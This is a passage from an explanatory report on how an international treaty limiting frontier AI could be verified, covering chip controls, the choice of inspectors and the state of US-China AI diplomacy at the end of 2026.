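Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Companies could also move banned work to a country outside the treaty. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore need either many more members soon or tight control of chip exports.

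Chip controls would depend on countries other than the United States and China. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan has TSMC. Taiwan poses a special problem because China claims it and it has no seat at the UN. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades without treating it as a member state, under an arrangement that involves the United States. An AI agency could try something similar with chip factories.

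Other countries may resent rules written by the United States and China. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) urges India to use the competition between the two to influence how an AI incident and a dangerous capability are defined, before they settle the definitions alone. India complained that the nuclear order locked in the advantage of the states that had nuclear weapons first. An AI treaty that banned new training but let leading companies keep their existing models would invite the same complaint. Many countries might join only if they could use those models too.

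### Who should inspect?

Inspectors from a rival state have the strongest motive to find a violation, and their own government will believe them. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty, and Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency, ABACC, for over 30 years. But they also have the strongest motive to steal secrets, and countries without their own inspectors would have to rely on the superpowers' findings.

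Inspectors from neutral countries may seem safer, although it can be hard to agree on which countries are neutral. After the Korean War, Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia supplied teams to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The American-led command in the South accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of spying and the North of obstructing the teams, and in 1956 it ended the inspections in the South. Few neutral countries have people who know how to train a frontier model, and those people may have worked for the companies they would be inspecting.

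A new international agency could hire from every country and keep records that all members trust, but it would take years to build. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, opened for signature in January 1993, and its inspectors started work in 1997. States also have some say in who inspects them, since any country may reject an IAEA inspector without giving a reason.

Negotiators could combine the three options, as the MIRI draft partly does by having American and Chinese inspectors work alongside an international technical body. A neutral country could also run the third party's computers in Cankaya's audit room. Combining the options seems most promising for the two superpowers, because each would trust its own people's findings and the third party could help persuade everyone else.

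### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Arms control more broadly fared poorly in 2026. New START expired in February without a successor, and NPT members failed to agree on a final document at that year's review conference. Perry World House still thinks agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces are possible, partly because concern about AI has already led to modest cooperation.

In September the American and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks describes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. Even the incident channel would need groundwork. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones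 to pass on. On 10 November Bessent outlined plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this would work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts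 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue's promised November session separately from the leaders' talks.

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when AI passes agreed levels of capability, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Two days later, the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Tribune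 also lists India, Japan and South Korea as non-signatories.

In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations from a long-running American-Chinese dialogue. They include human control over cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, and a military hotline. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, mentions no inspectors or chip tracking and says neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

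Shih and colleagues deal directly with verification in a paper published on 24 November. They discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check, and group the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop these methods in a way that both trust.

| Agreement or proposal | Support | Verification |
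|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | Both governments | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November | Both governments, according to Bessent | None announced |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Both leaders, according to Trump | No details |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September | At first 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the EU | Asks states to explore an institution that could enable it |
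| Sisson and Jiang's proposals, September | Two researchers | None in the press account |
| Shih and colleagues' paper, November | Twelve researchers | Its main subject |

Some governments with few AI chips have asked for verification, but the United States and China, which own most of them, have not publicly done so. American experts disagree about whether dialogue between the two countries should aim for limits on their AI. Chris McGuire, a former official, wants it to lead to some limits on both sides. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and that even agreeing on red lines is too much to hope for in the next phase. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China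 AI safety talks*.

That seems right for a treaty like the MIRI draft, though positions on smaller steps can change quickly. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and two months later he announced joint ones. He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That meeting would give them an early chance to say what the guardrails are and whether anyone will check them.
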